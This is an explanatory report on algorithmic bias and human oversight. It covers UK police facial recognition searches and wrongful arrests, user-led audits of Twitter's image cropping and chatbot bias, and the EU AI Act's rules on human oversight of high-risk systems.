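A trained operator looks through the search results. If the operator confirms a match, an investigating officer compares the faces again. EU law also requires two people to check matches from some biometric systems. Under police rules, a match is intelligence, not evidence, and investigators must look for corroboration before they act on it.

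According to Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing*, police chiefs told the independent biometrics commissioner about the facial recognition search function five days after it went live, when the database already held 12 million custody images. The next commissioner, Paul Wiles, warned in 2017 that the uneven quality of these images could lead to "false intelligence or wrongful allegations".

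### The threshold that police raised for a month

A 2021 update made the software much better at finding people. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that Home Office tests the following year found seven times as many correct matches, but also more false positives for women than for men. The government then commissioned a fuller test from the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute.

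Police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold for suggesting matches. This greatly reduced the bias, but it also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained about getting fewer leads, and the council reversed its decision the following month.

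The public heard about the bias in December 2025, when the government published the National Physical Laboratory's report. The data protection regulator, the ICO, had heard only a week or so earlier. Its deputy commissioner said in the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was disappointing the ICO hadn't been told sooner, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police. If the regulator didn't know, many of the officers checking matches probably didn't either.

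DIGIT, a technology news site, reports the laboratory's results as false positive identification rates. This rate is usually the share of searches for people not in the database that return at least one candidate. The figure for Black women comes from POST.

| Person in the probe image | False positive rate | Searches with a false candidate, per 10,000 for people not in the database |
|---|---|---|
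| White | 0.04% | 4 |
| Asian | 4.0% | 400 |
| Black | 5.5% | 550 |
| Black women | 9.9% | 990 |

These rates apply only at certain settings. The Home Office and the chiefs' council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which setting police now use.

It is hard to tell how many good leads police lost because of the higher threshold. The share of searches returning a possible match fell from 56% to 14%, which would mean about 10,500 fewer such searches a month if police ran 25,000. If the laboratory's rates applied at the old setting, at most a tenth of all searches could have returned false candidates for people not in the database, even if every suspect had been a Black woman. Most of the lost results would then have included the right person, and the forces would have had good reason to complain. But officers often search with blurred or badly lit images, and the software may return far more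 wrong faces for those than it did in the laboratory. The chiefs' council could have tested this by rerunning solved cases at both thresholds and counting how often the offender appeared in the results.

### What one list can tell an officer

A list of candidates for a Black suspect is less reliable than a list for a white suspect, but it doesn't look less reliable. How much less reliable it is depends on how often the people police search for are in the database. The table assumes that the software finds 99% of the people who are in the database, which is roughly what the Home Office reports for the setting police use, and that the laboratory's false positive rates also apply.

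| Suspects who are in the database | Lists without the right person, white suspects | Lists without the right person, Black suspects |
|---|---|---|
| 9 in 10 | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 163 |
| 5 in 10 | 1 in 2,476 | 1 in 19 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 276 | 1 in 3 |

On the same assumptions, if a system returns possible matches in 56% of searches, slightly more than half of the suspects are in its database, so the middle row may be closest to reality. Officers who knew these figures would want stronger corroboration before arresting a Black suspect, but they might reasonably see no need for it if they knew only that the software was over 99% accurate at finding people.

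About 140 searches in each group would be enough to reveal a gap this large, by the formula applied earlier to a diagnostic tool. But every search would have to be for someone known not to be in the database. The laboratory knew this because it chose the images, whereas an officer trying to identify a stranger can't know it.

### Being told that two faces match

People are bad at comparing unfamiliar faces. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, gave people lists of candidates that software had picked from a large collection of passport photographs. Students made mistakes on more than half of the lists of adult faces. Passport officers who used the system daily did no better, but specially trained facial examiners were 20 percentage points more accurate. Practice alone therefore doesn't seem to make people good at checking matches,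 though careful selection and training might.

Searching a huge database makes matches harder to check. The software picks the faces most similar to the suspect's out of 19 million, so even the wrong person can look very much like the suspect. An officer who thinks the resemblance is too close to be a coincidence may be forgetting how many faces the software searched.

A suggested answer also influences people. In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, Fysh and Bindemann (2018) showed people pairs of faces already labeled as the same person or as different people. Most labels were correct, but people made more mistakes on pairs with a wrong label. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) found that labels changed how much similarity people required before they called two faces a match. People who saw a label could still tell matching pairs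 from non-matching ones as well as people who saw none, so they had not stopped looking carefully. The label had the same effect whether people thought it came from a computer or a person.

Suppose a reviewer without a label accepts 80% of true matches and 20% of false ones. If the reviewer is told that the faces match and relaxes the standard somewhat, these rates might rise to 91% and 37%, even though the reviewer's ability to tell faces apart hasn't changed. The table applies these rates to two reviewers in turn.

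| | White suspects | Black suspects |
|---|---|---|
| False candidates in 10,000 searches for people not in the database | 4 | 550 |
| Left after two reviewers who ignore the suggestion | 0.2 | 22 |
| Left after two reviewers influenced by it | 0.5 | 75 |

Reviewers remove most of the errors in every case, but the ratio of errors between the groups stays the same. Reviewers influenced by the software keep 83% of the true matches, compared with 64% for the others, so influence from good software has some benefit.

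The example probably overestimates the second reviewer. An investigator sees a match that a trained colleague has already confirmed, and the experiment by Howard and colleagues suggests that a colleague's opinion is as influential as a computer's. The same resemblance may also mislead both reviewers. People tend to have more trouble telling apart faces of other races, so a mostly white police force might reject a smaller share of the false candidates for Black suspects. However, the labeling experiments used volunteers looking at pairs of faces, and an officer with a case file has other reasons to doubt a match.

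### The arrest of Alvi Choudhury

In January 2026, police handcuffed Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at home in Southampton. Thames Valley Police were investigating a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, 100 miles away, and a facial recognition search had matched Choudhury to the security footage. Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that Choudhury had never been to the city and offered evidence of work meetings in Southampton on the day of the crime. Police still kept him in custody for nearly ten hours.

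Choudhury, who has a beard, thought the burglar looked about 18, with lighter skin, a bigger nose and no facial hair. He said the similarities were brown skin and curly hair. He also said the officers who came to interview him knew he was the wrong man once they had compared the footage with his picture. If so, a visual check before the arrest could have prevented it.

The force apologised for the distress but denied that the arrest was unlawful or that racial profiling had influenced it. Its spokesperson said officers had relied on their "own visual assessment" that Choudhury was the man in the footage. They made that assessment after the software had picked him out, so it was not independent. The force had also admitted to Choudhury that the arrest may have resulted from bias in the technology.

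But an officer told him there was no need to raise the case so the wider organisation could learn from it, because facial recognition was already under strategic review. This is a strange reason not to report an error, since the people conducting that review need to know about errors.

Choudhury's photograph was in the database because police had already wrongly arrested him in 2021, after someone attacked him on a night out. They released him without charge but kept the photograph, and they now hold a second one. Anyone whose photograph stays in the database can become a false candidate in later searches. If police wrongly arrest people from one group more often, keeping their photographs exposes that group to more false matches, even when the software is equally accurate for everyone.

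### What Parliament and the inspectors asked

On 19 March 2026, the chair of Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wrote to the Home Secretary about cases like Choudhury's (*Facial Recognition Technology*, 2026). The chair asked whether police were still using the old algorithm and whether they would have to use its replacement at settings without significant bias. The chair also asked how many arrests had relied on a wrong match and how the Home Office kept track of them.

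The case for human checking rests partly on the number of wrongful arrests. According to internal documents that Wilding and Boffey saw, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from database searches by November 2025. But in the month of Choudhury's arrest, South Wales Police paid damages to a Black man whom officers had wrongly arrested and held for 13 hours after using facial recognition. Nobody knows how many people police have questioned, but not arrested, because of a wrong match.

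His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary, which inspects police forces, published findings on retrospective facial recognition in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which draws on the *Guardian*'s coverage, reports that some investigators didn't know that search results were intelligence, not evidence, and that some did not always look for enough corroboration before acting on a possible match. In a small number of cases, officers relied on the results so heavily that they took inappropriate action. Users also searched with blurred images or images containing several faces, and forces had kept custody photographs that they should have deleted.

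Ignorance of the rule is a more basic problem than automation bias. Investigators who think a match is evidence have no reason to look for more, however good they are at comparing faces. Training can fix this more easily than it can fix poor face matching, but by December 2025 the police had already reissued their training and guidance on manual checks in response to the laboratory's results. The Home Office expected the inspection to begin in the following months, so both had probably gone out before inspectors spoke to many of these investigators.

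Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reports that the inspectorate had itself recommended in 2025 that forces check images against the database before closing any investigation. This could solve crimes that police would otherwise stop investigating, but it would also add searches in cases with little other evidence to compare a match with.

*Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software, cites the inspectorate as saying that police ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026 and that 74% of them returned at least one possible match. POST counted 252,798 searches in 2024, so use appears to be growing. The 74% is much higher than the 14% that the chiefs' council found at its stricter threshold, though the two figures may not cover exactly the same searches.

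The data regulator has also audited five police forces' procedures and made 107 recommendations, all of which the forces accepted at least in part, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*.

### New York and other American cases

In April 2025, New York police arrested Trevis Williams for public lewdness after a facial recognition search. Williams is 6 feet 2 inches tall, and he says the man police were looking for was 5 feet 6. The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report* says Williams spent two days in custody. His lawyer, Diane Akerman, said prosecutors continued the case even after the defence showed them evidence that he had been nowhere near the scene.

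A face search leaves out height because a photograph of a face doesn't reveal it, though a witness or a wide camera shot might. As with Choudhury's work meetings, the independent evidence existed and was easy to understand, but the authorities did not act on it in time.

The city's Department of Investigation included a letter about the case in a report it released on 17 November 2026. It found that the police department largely complied with a city law on disclosing surveillance technology, but had gaps in training, oversight and record keeping. The British inspectors had reported similar weaknesses in training and oversight less than a week earlier. Without good records, a police department can't calculate how often its reviewers accept a wrong match, or whether they do so more often for some groups.

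According to *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026), police in Jacksonville, Florida, treated possible matches from a facial recognition search as probable cause, the legal standard for making an arrest, instead of as leads to investigate.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to facial recognition by March 2026. Most of the people arrested were not white, though one was a white grandmother from Tennessee who spent nearly six months in jail. The true number is probably higher, since many wrongly accused people may never learn that facial recognition played a part. The Legal Aid Society, which represented Williams, says it has seen seven such arrests in New York alone over five years.

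### The case for relying on manual checks

The Home Office argues that no decision rests on the algorithm alone and that reviewing every match reduces the risk of investigating the wrong person. This argument has some merit. If even 1,000 of the 25,000 monthly searches were for Black people not in the database, the laboratory's rate would produce 55 false candidates a month. Only a handful of wrongful arrests have come to light, so although many may be unreported, reviewers are almost certainly rejecting a large share of the false candidates.

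A stricter threshold also harms people, because some of the suspects it hides will be guilty of serious crimes, and some may offend again. Without the software, police would have to rely more on eyewitnesses and on officers who think they recognise someone, and these methods also lead to wrongful arrests. Police also use the searches to identify missing or dead people, where a false candidate is less likely to lead to an arrest.

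The argument is weaker as a defence of the bias, because manual checks can reduce errors for everyone and still leave Black people with most of them. When the chiefs' council lowered the threshold again, it relied on reviewers to reject the additional false candidates. The Home Office's summary gives no figures on how well reviewers do this, and the laboratory tested only the software.

Such a test would be fairly simple. The Home Office could add probe images of volunteers who are not in the database to operators' ordinary work, and record how often operators and then investigators confirmed a match for each racial group. It could also hide from some investigators whether the operator had confirmed the match, perhaps by mixing in candidates the operator had rejected. If those investigators caught more errors, police would have an easy way to improve the second check.

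### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from Idemia. Its other *Summary* (2025), on tests of this algorithm, says that at some settings it searches accurately with no significant demographic variation in performance. When the results came out, officials expected to try it in operational use in early 2026. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, now says that forces will be able to introduce it from 2027. That is more than two years after police chiefs learned of the bias.

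A better algorithm could help more than better reviewers, because officers would have fewer false candidates to reject. But even good algorithms can have much higher error rates for some groups than for others. CaraComp cites research, reported by the Federation of American Scientists, which found that the best-performing system as of March 2025 had a false positive rate 358 times higher for West African women over 65 than for Eastern European men between 35 and 50. The harm this causes depends on the rates themselves. If the lower rate were one in a million, the higher one would be about one in 2,800, and most officers would never come across such an error.

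The choice of setting could also bring the problem back. The Home Office plans to recommend settings based on the laboratory's evidence, but says the police can consider changing them nationally "as a matter of operational policy". The chiefs' council made such a change in 2024, when it gave up a less biased setting to get more leads. The government has also promised a legal requirement to test such technologies for bias, and an independent watchdog that could seek a court injunction against forces that break the rules. To prevent another reversal, the rules will have to cover the threshold police use, as the parliamentary committee asked in March, and not only the algorithm.

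## Members of the public who found biases themselves

In 2020, users of Twitter (now X) investigated whether the site's software for cropping photographs favoured white people by posting different photographs to see what changed. People usually know who is in the photographs they post, whereas police officers can't easily measure how often facial recognition is wrong because they don't know who the suspect is. Twitter's own researchers later confirmed that the cropping software favoured white people, although some of the users' other suspicions turned out to be wrong.

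### How Twitter's users tested its cropping

From 2018, Twitter used an AI model to choose which part of a photograph to show in people's feeds. The company had trained the model on records of where people look in pictures, according to its *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021). The model scored each part of a photograph by how likely it was to attract attention, and the software cropped the photograph around the highest-scoring point.

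*Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) describes how users began to suspect a bias in Twitter's image previews. In September 2020, a researcher named Madland tweeted about the video-call service Zoom, which had failed to recognise a Black colleague's face. Madland's screenshot showed both men side by side, but Twitter's preview showed only Madland, who has lighter skin. He swapped the two men's positions and posted the picture again, and the preview still showed only Madland.

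Another user put Barack Obama at one end of a long image and Senator Mitch McConnell at the other, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was on. Someone suggested that the cause might be McConnell's red tie, so the user swapped it with Obama's blue one, but the preview still showed McConnell. Other users varied the background, the contrast and the number of faces, and tried cartoon characters and dogs.

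Swapping positions and ties was a good way to rule out other explanations for a particular crop. But a single pair of photographs can't show a general bias, because even an unbiased algorithm would choose the white person about half the time. People were probably also more likely to share pairs that seemed to show racism. *Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021) reports that when one user ran a more systematic test of 92 pairs, the algorithm favoured Black faces.

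### What Twitter's own tests found

Twitter had tested the model for bias before using it. Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020) says the company joined faces from two groups into one image, 200 times for each pair of groups, and found no racial or gender bias. After the complaints, Yee and colleagues at Twitter repeated the test with 10,000 pairs of celebrity photographs for each comparison.

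| Comparison | How often the software chose the first |
|---|---|
| White people and Black people | 54% |
| White women and Black women | 57% |
| White men and Black men | 52% |
| Women and men | 58% |
| White women and Black men | 64% |

Users were right that the software favoured white people, though the bias was much smaller than the most popular examples suggested. Some had complained that it chose men over women, but overall it favoured women, and by more than it favoured white people.

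Two hundred pairs are too few to detect a bias of this size reliably. If the software chooses the white face 54% of the time, a test with 200 pairs will give a statistically significant result only about one time in five. Detecting the bias four times out of five takes about 1,200 pairs. Twitter could therefore have run its first test correctly and still missed the problem.

The choice of photographs also affects the result. Yee and colleagues tentatively suggest that the model responds to contrast, and that lighter skin stands out more against the dark backgrounds common in celebrity photographs. The user's 92 pairs had white backgrounds, which could explain why the model favoured Black faces in them. When the researchers scored each photograph separately instead of joining two together, the model's preference among men switched from white to Black.

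The software also turned small differences in score into large differences in how often each person appeared. If two faces scored 0.51 and 0.50, it always centred the crop on the first, so everybody who posted that photograph saw the second person cut out.

Twitter chose to show photographs of standard shapes in full rather than trying to correct the model. It began testing this change in its phone apps in March 2021 and had released it to everyone by May, with an accurate preview for the person posting. The company concluded that how to crop an image "is a decision best made by people".

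### The complaint about women's bodies

In January 2019, more than a year before Madland's tweet, a user noticed that Twitter's preview of a photograph of four AI researchers kept both men's heads in the frame but cropped out both women's heads and showed their chests. Few people joined the discussion, and the complaint had little effect.

When Twitter eventually investigated, it checked 100 photographs of men and 100 of women and found that the crop missed the head in about three from each group. These crops centred on things like the number on a sports shirt, and Twitter concluded there was no evidence of a bias towards women's bodies.

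In *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane instead tested full-length photographs of women on red carpets in front of company logos, the kind that had prompted many of the complaints. Twitter's crop emphasised the woman's body in 138 of 336 (41%). Google's and Apple's models kept the face in almost all of them. Logos and accessories had probably drawn Twitter's model away from the face.

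So users had noticed a real problem that didn't show up in Twitter's more general sample. But Prabhu and colleagues included no photographs of men, so their test doesn't show that the model crops men in front of logos any better. A model that tends to select logos could produce these crops without treating women's bodies differently from men's, though the crops can still be demeaning.

### Everyday algorithm auditing

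Shen and colleagues use the term "everyday algorithm auditing" for the way people discover and investigate harmful behaviour in software they use. They collected 15 cases and divided the process into four stages: someone notices a problem, others hear about it, people propose and test explanations, and ideally the problem gets fixed.

Some problems are obvious from one example, such as Google Photos labelling a programmer's Black friends as gorillas. Other problems require a comparison. Sweeney, a professor of government and technology, found that searching for her own name brought up an advert about arrest records, but to show discrimination she had to search for many names and compare the results statistically.

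Users sometimes find problems that developers have overlooked. Shen and colleagues mention a product team that spent many months reducing gender and racial bias in image-captioning software, then learned after release that the software labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches". Personal experience seems to help people notice bias. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) cites research by DeVos and colleagues in which people's own encounters with social bias guided where they looked. In the experiments with skewed training data, Black participants were more likely than white participants to notice the skew.

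However, Shen and colleagues found their cases through news reports and social media, so the cases could not include biases that nobody noticed. They show that users can detect bias, but not how often they do. Several of the people who found the biases, including Sweeney, were experts.

Researchers have since built tools to make this kind of auditing easier. In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 45 university students to look for harmful output from the image generator Stable Diffusion. The students could see images from two prompts side by side, and 74% of their 164 reports involved a comparison. One student from Pakistan saw nothing wrong with the images of "Pakistani people" until they appeared beside images of "Indian people", which were much better quality. The study had no group without the comparison feature, so it can't show how many of these problems students would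 have found anyway.

AI can also help people find failures. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), 71 people tried to provoke various kinds of failure in a shopping chatbot. With AI assistance, their success rate rose from 4.0% to 14.2%. But they often accepted the assistant's assessment of what counted as a failure with little change, so automation bias could affect the audit too.

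### The Bias-a-Thon

Anyone can test a chatbot for bias by asking it the same question twice with one word changed. In autumn 2023, Penn State held a three-week competition, the Bias-a-Thon, in which students and staff wrote prompts to make AI tools give biased answers. The winner received $1,000. Guo, Venkit and colleagues report in *Exposing AI Bias by Crowdsourcing* that 52 people submitted 75 valid prompts, most of them tried on ChatGPT.

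The researchers excluded nine prompts, some for low quality, and ran versions of the other 66 on nine language models. They counted 53 of the 66 prompts (80%) as reproducible and sorted them into eight kinds of bias: gender; race, ethnicity and religion; age; disability; language; history; culture; and politics. In some entries, chatbots assumed that engineers were men, assigned speakers of a dialect to one-bedroom homes and speakers of the standard language to four-bedroom ones, or wrote ten love stories with no gay couples. According to Penn State, the winning entry showed that chatbots judged people with clear skin more trustworthy than people with acne.

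The 80% figure comes from a lenient test. When a prompt asked for a choice between two options, it counted as reproducible if at least one of the nine models chose the same option in more than 70% of 20 attempts. If all nine models chose at random, nearly a third of these prompts would still pass.

The test also ignored which option a model preferred. One participant gave a chatbot the sentence "The doctor yelled at the nurse, because he was late" and asked who was late. The chatbot said the doctor, which the participant took as a sign that it assumed doctors were men. The test would have counted a model that always answered "the nurse" as reproducing this bias.

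For prompts that asked for a story or description, a single biased response from any model was enough. The nine models gave biased responses to these prompts between 17% and 29% of the time. These rates are probably a better guide to what users would see.

Guo and colleagues ran only prompts from the competition, so their test does not show that participants' intuitive prompts worked as well as experts' technical methods, as Penn State says. Most of the nine participants they interviewed worked or studied in computing or related fields. More importantly, everyone who entered the competition was looking for bias. In Kuhl and Bush's hiring experiment, where nobody had mentioned bias, hardly anyone reported it.

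### Coaching people as they write prompts

An AI tool could remind people to think about bias while they use it. Penn State's *Prompt coaching tool raises user awareness of bias in generative AI systems* (2026) describes an image generator that comments on a prompt before producing a picture. If someone asks for beautiful girls in a forest, it warns that the prompt defines female beauty by appearance and suggests "enchanting individuals in a forest" instead.

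In an experiment with 344 people, those who got coaching on inclusiveness reported more awareness of bias than those who got no coaching. They were also more confident that they could write effective prompts than people who got no coaching or coaching on something else. But they found the tool more frustrating than having no coaching. It had also warned someone who asked for "a cute toad".

Participants reported their own awareness, so these results don't show that anyone became better at recognising biased images. Some complained that the system warned them about bias and then produced biased images anyway. Rewording a prompt may avoid a stereotype in one image, but the model will still produce it for other users.

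### Why credit and welfare scores are harder to test

Twitter's users could rerun the software with one thing changed, compare the results side by side and publish them where thousands of people could try the same test. Users of other systems in Shen and colleagues' collection had some of these advantages, but not always all.

| System and complaint | Could users rerun it? | Could they pool findings? | What happened |
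|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter favoured white faces | Yes, by posting another picture | Yes, on Twitter | Twitter showed most photographs in full |
| Google Translate assigned stereotyped genders to jobs | Yes, by entering another sentence | Yes, on social media | Google announced a fix, but the problem reappeared in other languages |
| Booking.com gave bad hotels at least 2.5 out of 10 | Yes, by entering different ratings | Hardly, except in hotel reviews | Booking.com later lowered the minimum to 1 |
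| Yelp hid good reviews of businesses that refused to buy adverts | Only partly | Yes, on Yelp's forums | Lawsuits failed, and nobody proved the bias |

Credit applicants are less able to detect bias than any of these users. Hansson, a technology entrepreneur, discovered that his Apple Card's credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although she had a better credit score and they filed joint tax returns. Married couples can make this comparison, but strangers rarely know each other's limits or finances, and nobody can apply again as a person of another sex or race. To show that a lender refused one group more often than another, applicants would have to pool results from many people with similar finances. People claiming welfare may not even know that software has scored them.

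Personalised chatbots could also make comparisons harder. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) argues that existing audits can miss harms that arise from how each person interacts with the system. If a chatbot gives a man and a woman different career advice, the reason could be their gender or something either of them told it months ago.

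People also have to think of the right comparison. Twitter's 2021 analysis covered only race and gender. The company published the analysis and its code in May, and in August it held a week-long contest to find other biases. Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* reports that entrants found the software favored slimmer and younger faces, English over Arabic script in memes, and emojis with lighter skin. The software also rarely chose people with white hair. In *Twitter's algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward*, Kayser-Bril points out that anyone could test the algorithm by posting pictures, so people could have tested for these biases earlier.

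### Getting the developer to act

Users can sometimes work around a bias they have found. One contest entrant showed that adding a border to a picture prevented Twitter from cropping it. Some TikTok users deliberately watched and commented on videos by LGBTQ+ people and people of colour, which they believed the algorithm was suppressing. But only the developer can change the system for everyone. Twitter went on cropping photographs for more than two years after the complaint about women's heads in January 2019.

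Public embarrassment gave Twitter a reason to act in 2020, and the fix was fairly easy because it could show pictures uncropped. A lender with a biased algorithm would still have to decide whom to lend to. Kayser-Bril argues that companies generally have little incentive to look for bias, since the people it harms are often not paying customers. Twitter's contest paid $7,000 in prizes altogether, less than the average reward for finding a single security flaw. Kayser-Bril wanted regulators to put more pressure on companies, but wrote in 2021 that the agencies enforcing discrimination law were underfunded and unable to assess algorithms for bias.

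## The EU law that requires human oversight

The European Union's AI Act will make human oversight compulsory for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. A system is high-risk if it performs a safety function in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or if its intended use is on a list that includes recruitment, credit scoring and identifying people by their faces. The developer (the "provider" in the Act) will have to design the system so that people can oversee it, and the organisation using it (the "deployer") will have to appoint those people. The Act became law in 2024, but amendments in July 2026 postponed these duties until December 2027 at the earliest.

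### What overseers must be able to do

The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the text that includes the amendments, lists five things a system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

1. Understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance.
2. Remain aware of automation bias, especially when the system makes recommendations for a person to act on.
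3. Interpret the output correctly.
4. Decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
5. Interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

Understanding a system's limitations is probably the hardest of these when the system is biased. Watching for anomalies won't necessarily help, because a tool that has always ranked older applicants slightly too low shows no anomaly when it does so again. Remaining aware of automation bias is easier but may not be enough. In the first Lahore trial, wrong advice misled the physicians despite their training.

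The power to override is useful when an overseer has information about a case that the system lacks. Stopping the system affects all its cases. To stop a recruitment tool because it is unfair to one group, an overseer must first detect the pattern, and Article 14 does not require the tool to display its error rates for each group.

For remote biometric identification, such as using facial recognition to identify people at a distance, the article also bars the deployer from acting on a match until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. It does not specify whether the second person may know the first person's conclusion, although the face-matching experiments suggest that knowing it would influence the second check. EU or national law can waive the two-person rule as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match is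 most likely to get someone detained.

### What developers must disclose and whom deployers must appoint

Overseers depend on the developer for much of what they know about a system's limitations. Under the European Commission's *Article 13*, the developer must give deployers instructions that cover the system's intended purpose, its accuracy, any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy, and the measures for human oversight. But the developer has to include performance for specific groups and information about the training and test data only "when appropriate".

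The article does not define "when appropriate", so developers will have to interpret it themselves until regulators or courts do. A developer that knows its system works badly for one group might have to disclose this anyway, because the instructions must also cover foreseeable risks to fundamental rights. Developers that never compared performance across groups would have less to disclose, though the Act separately requires them to look for bias in their data.

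The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell people when a system on the high-risk list helps to make decisions about them. If the deployer has reason to think that the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the developer and the regulator and suspend use of the system.

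The 2026 amendments kept the wording on competence and authority, according to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. They weakened a more general duty to educate staff about AI. Developers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy". Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they only have to take measures to support it, and do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

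Authority matters because some professionals interviewed by the Joint Research Centre were unwilling to challenge their employer's guidelines. It is less clear whether "support" includes enough time. An employer could give a competent recruiter full authority to override the tool, then expect them to review 400 CVs a day. Some organisations may do even less. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that when teams are asked about their oversight arrangements, they point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough.

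Article 26 also requires police who search recorded footage for a suspect to get approval from a judge or another independent authority within 48 hours, unless they are making an initial identification based on verifiable facts linked to the offence. If British police were subject to the Act, the search that led to Alvi Choudhury's arrest would probably have fallen under this exception. The article also bars police from relying solely on a match to make a decision that harms someone's legal position, which resembles the British rule that a match is intelligence and not evidence.

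### When the duties apply

Regulation 2026/1744 blames the postponement on late standards and on national authorities that were not ready.

| System | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and facial recognition | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| Regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |
| Either kind, if already on the market by the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
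| The same, if intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The exemption in the third row is broad. If a developer sells one copy of a recruitment tool before December 2027, it can keep selling that model afterwards without meeting the requirements, as long as the design stays the same. An employer could therefore buy an exempt tool in 2030. The exemption also gives developers a reason not to improve an old design.

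### Standards and guidance

The Act presumes that a system complies with a requirement if it meets the corresponding harmonised standard, a technical standard that the EU has listed in its Official Journal. A standard on oversight could therefore determine much of what Article 14 means in practice. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the Commission asked two European standards bodies in May 2023 to write standards for high-risk systems, and they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard, EN 18286 on quality management, came out in October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

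The oversight standard is still a draft. The German standards institute, DIN, opened it to public comment from August to October (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). According to DIN, the draft is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, and is not specific to any sector. It may therefore be little help to a hospital or employer deciding how many cases one person can properly review. In late November, the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to be more open about how these standards are made (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

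The Commission must also issue guidelines on Articles 13, 14 and 26. So far it has drafted guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. These were due in February 2026 but came out in May, according to Duball (2026) in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) leave the duties of developers and deployers to later documents. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), has published its own guideline on human oversight for use until the standards are ready.

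### The drafters' case and the critics' reply

The drafters made oversight one safeguard among several. Article 14 directs it in particular at risks that "persist despite the application of other requirements", which include risk management, data quality and accuracy. On this view, the developer is responsible for finding bias in the training data, so it is no great objection that a recruiter can't. The recruiter is there to deal with the remaining problems, such as an unusual applicant or a manager who uses the tool for a purpose it was not designed for. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes the drafters' aim that people should be able to oversee systems and "ensure that they are used as intended".

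The drafters can also defend the vague wording, because the same article has to cover a border camera, a loan model and a surgical robot, and a fixed limit on cases per reviewer would suit few of them. The drafters knew about automation bias, since they named it in the law.

Critics reply that the Act requires developers to enable people to oversee a system, but does not require anyone to show that the oversight works. Suppose an employer's reviewers have a clear manual, a warning about automation bias and an override button, and still accept nine out of ten of the tool's errors. The employer could plausibly argue that its reviewers have all five abilities on the list. A regulator could answer that Article 14 also requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", and that these reviewers evidently can't. The regulator's reading seems better, but the article doesn't say how effective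 oversight must be, so the regulator would have to decide how many missed errors are too many.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers how to check whether organisations meet these requirements. A checklist would take little effort, but the employer above would probably pass it. An experiment would be more informative. The employer could add made-up applications with wrong scores to the reviewers' ordinary work, just as the Home Office could test its operators with planted photographs. Under Green's proposal, agencies would need this kind of evidence to justify their oversight before adopting an algorithm. However, the employer would have to repeat the experiment after major updates, and the results might not apply to another employer's staff.

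That last problem is awkward for developers because they have to design a system for oversight before they know who will oversee it. It also makes blame hard to assign, since if reviewers miss a serious bias, the developer can say the deployer chose the wrong people, and the deployer can say the developer's instructions did not cover what to look for.

### One recruiter and a screening tool

Suppose an employer in France receives 1,000 applications a year and uses a tool that scores each CV from 0 to 100. The tool learned from hiring decisions at companies where few employees had taken a career break, so it gives low scores to people with gaps in their CVs, many of whom are mothers. The employer appoints a recruiter to oversee the tool.

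| What the recruiter must be able to do | What the recruiter needs to know | Does only the developer know this? |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the tool's limits | Whose CVs it learned from, and how well it works for each group | Yes, and it has to disclose this only "when appropriate" |
| Stay aware of automation bias | That people tend to accept recommendations | No, but the developer knows best which scores to doubt |
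| Interpret a score of 70 | Whether it predicts an interview, a job offer or good work | Yes, until the developer explains it |
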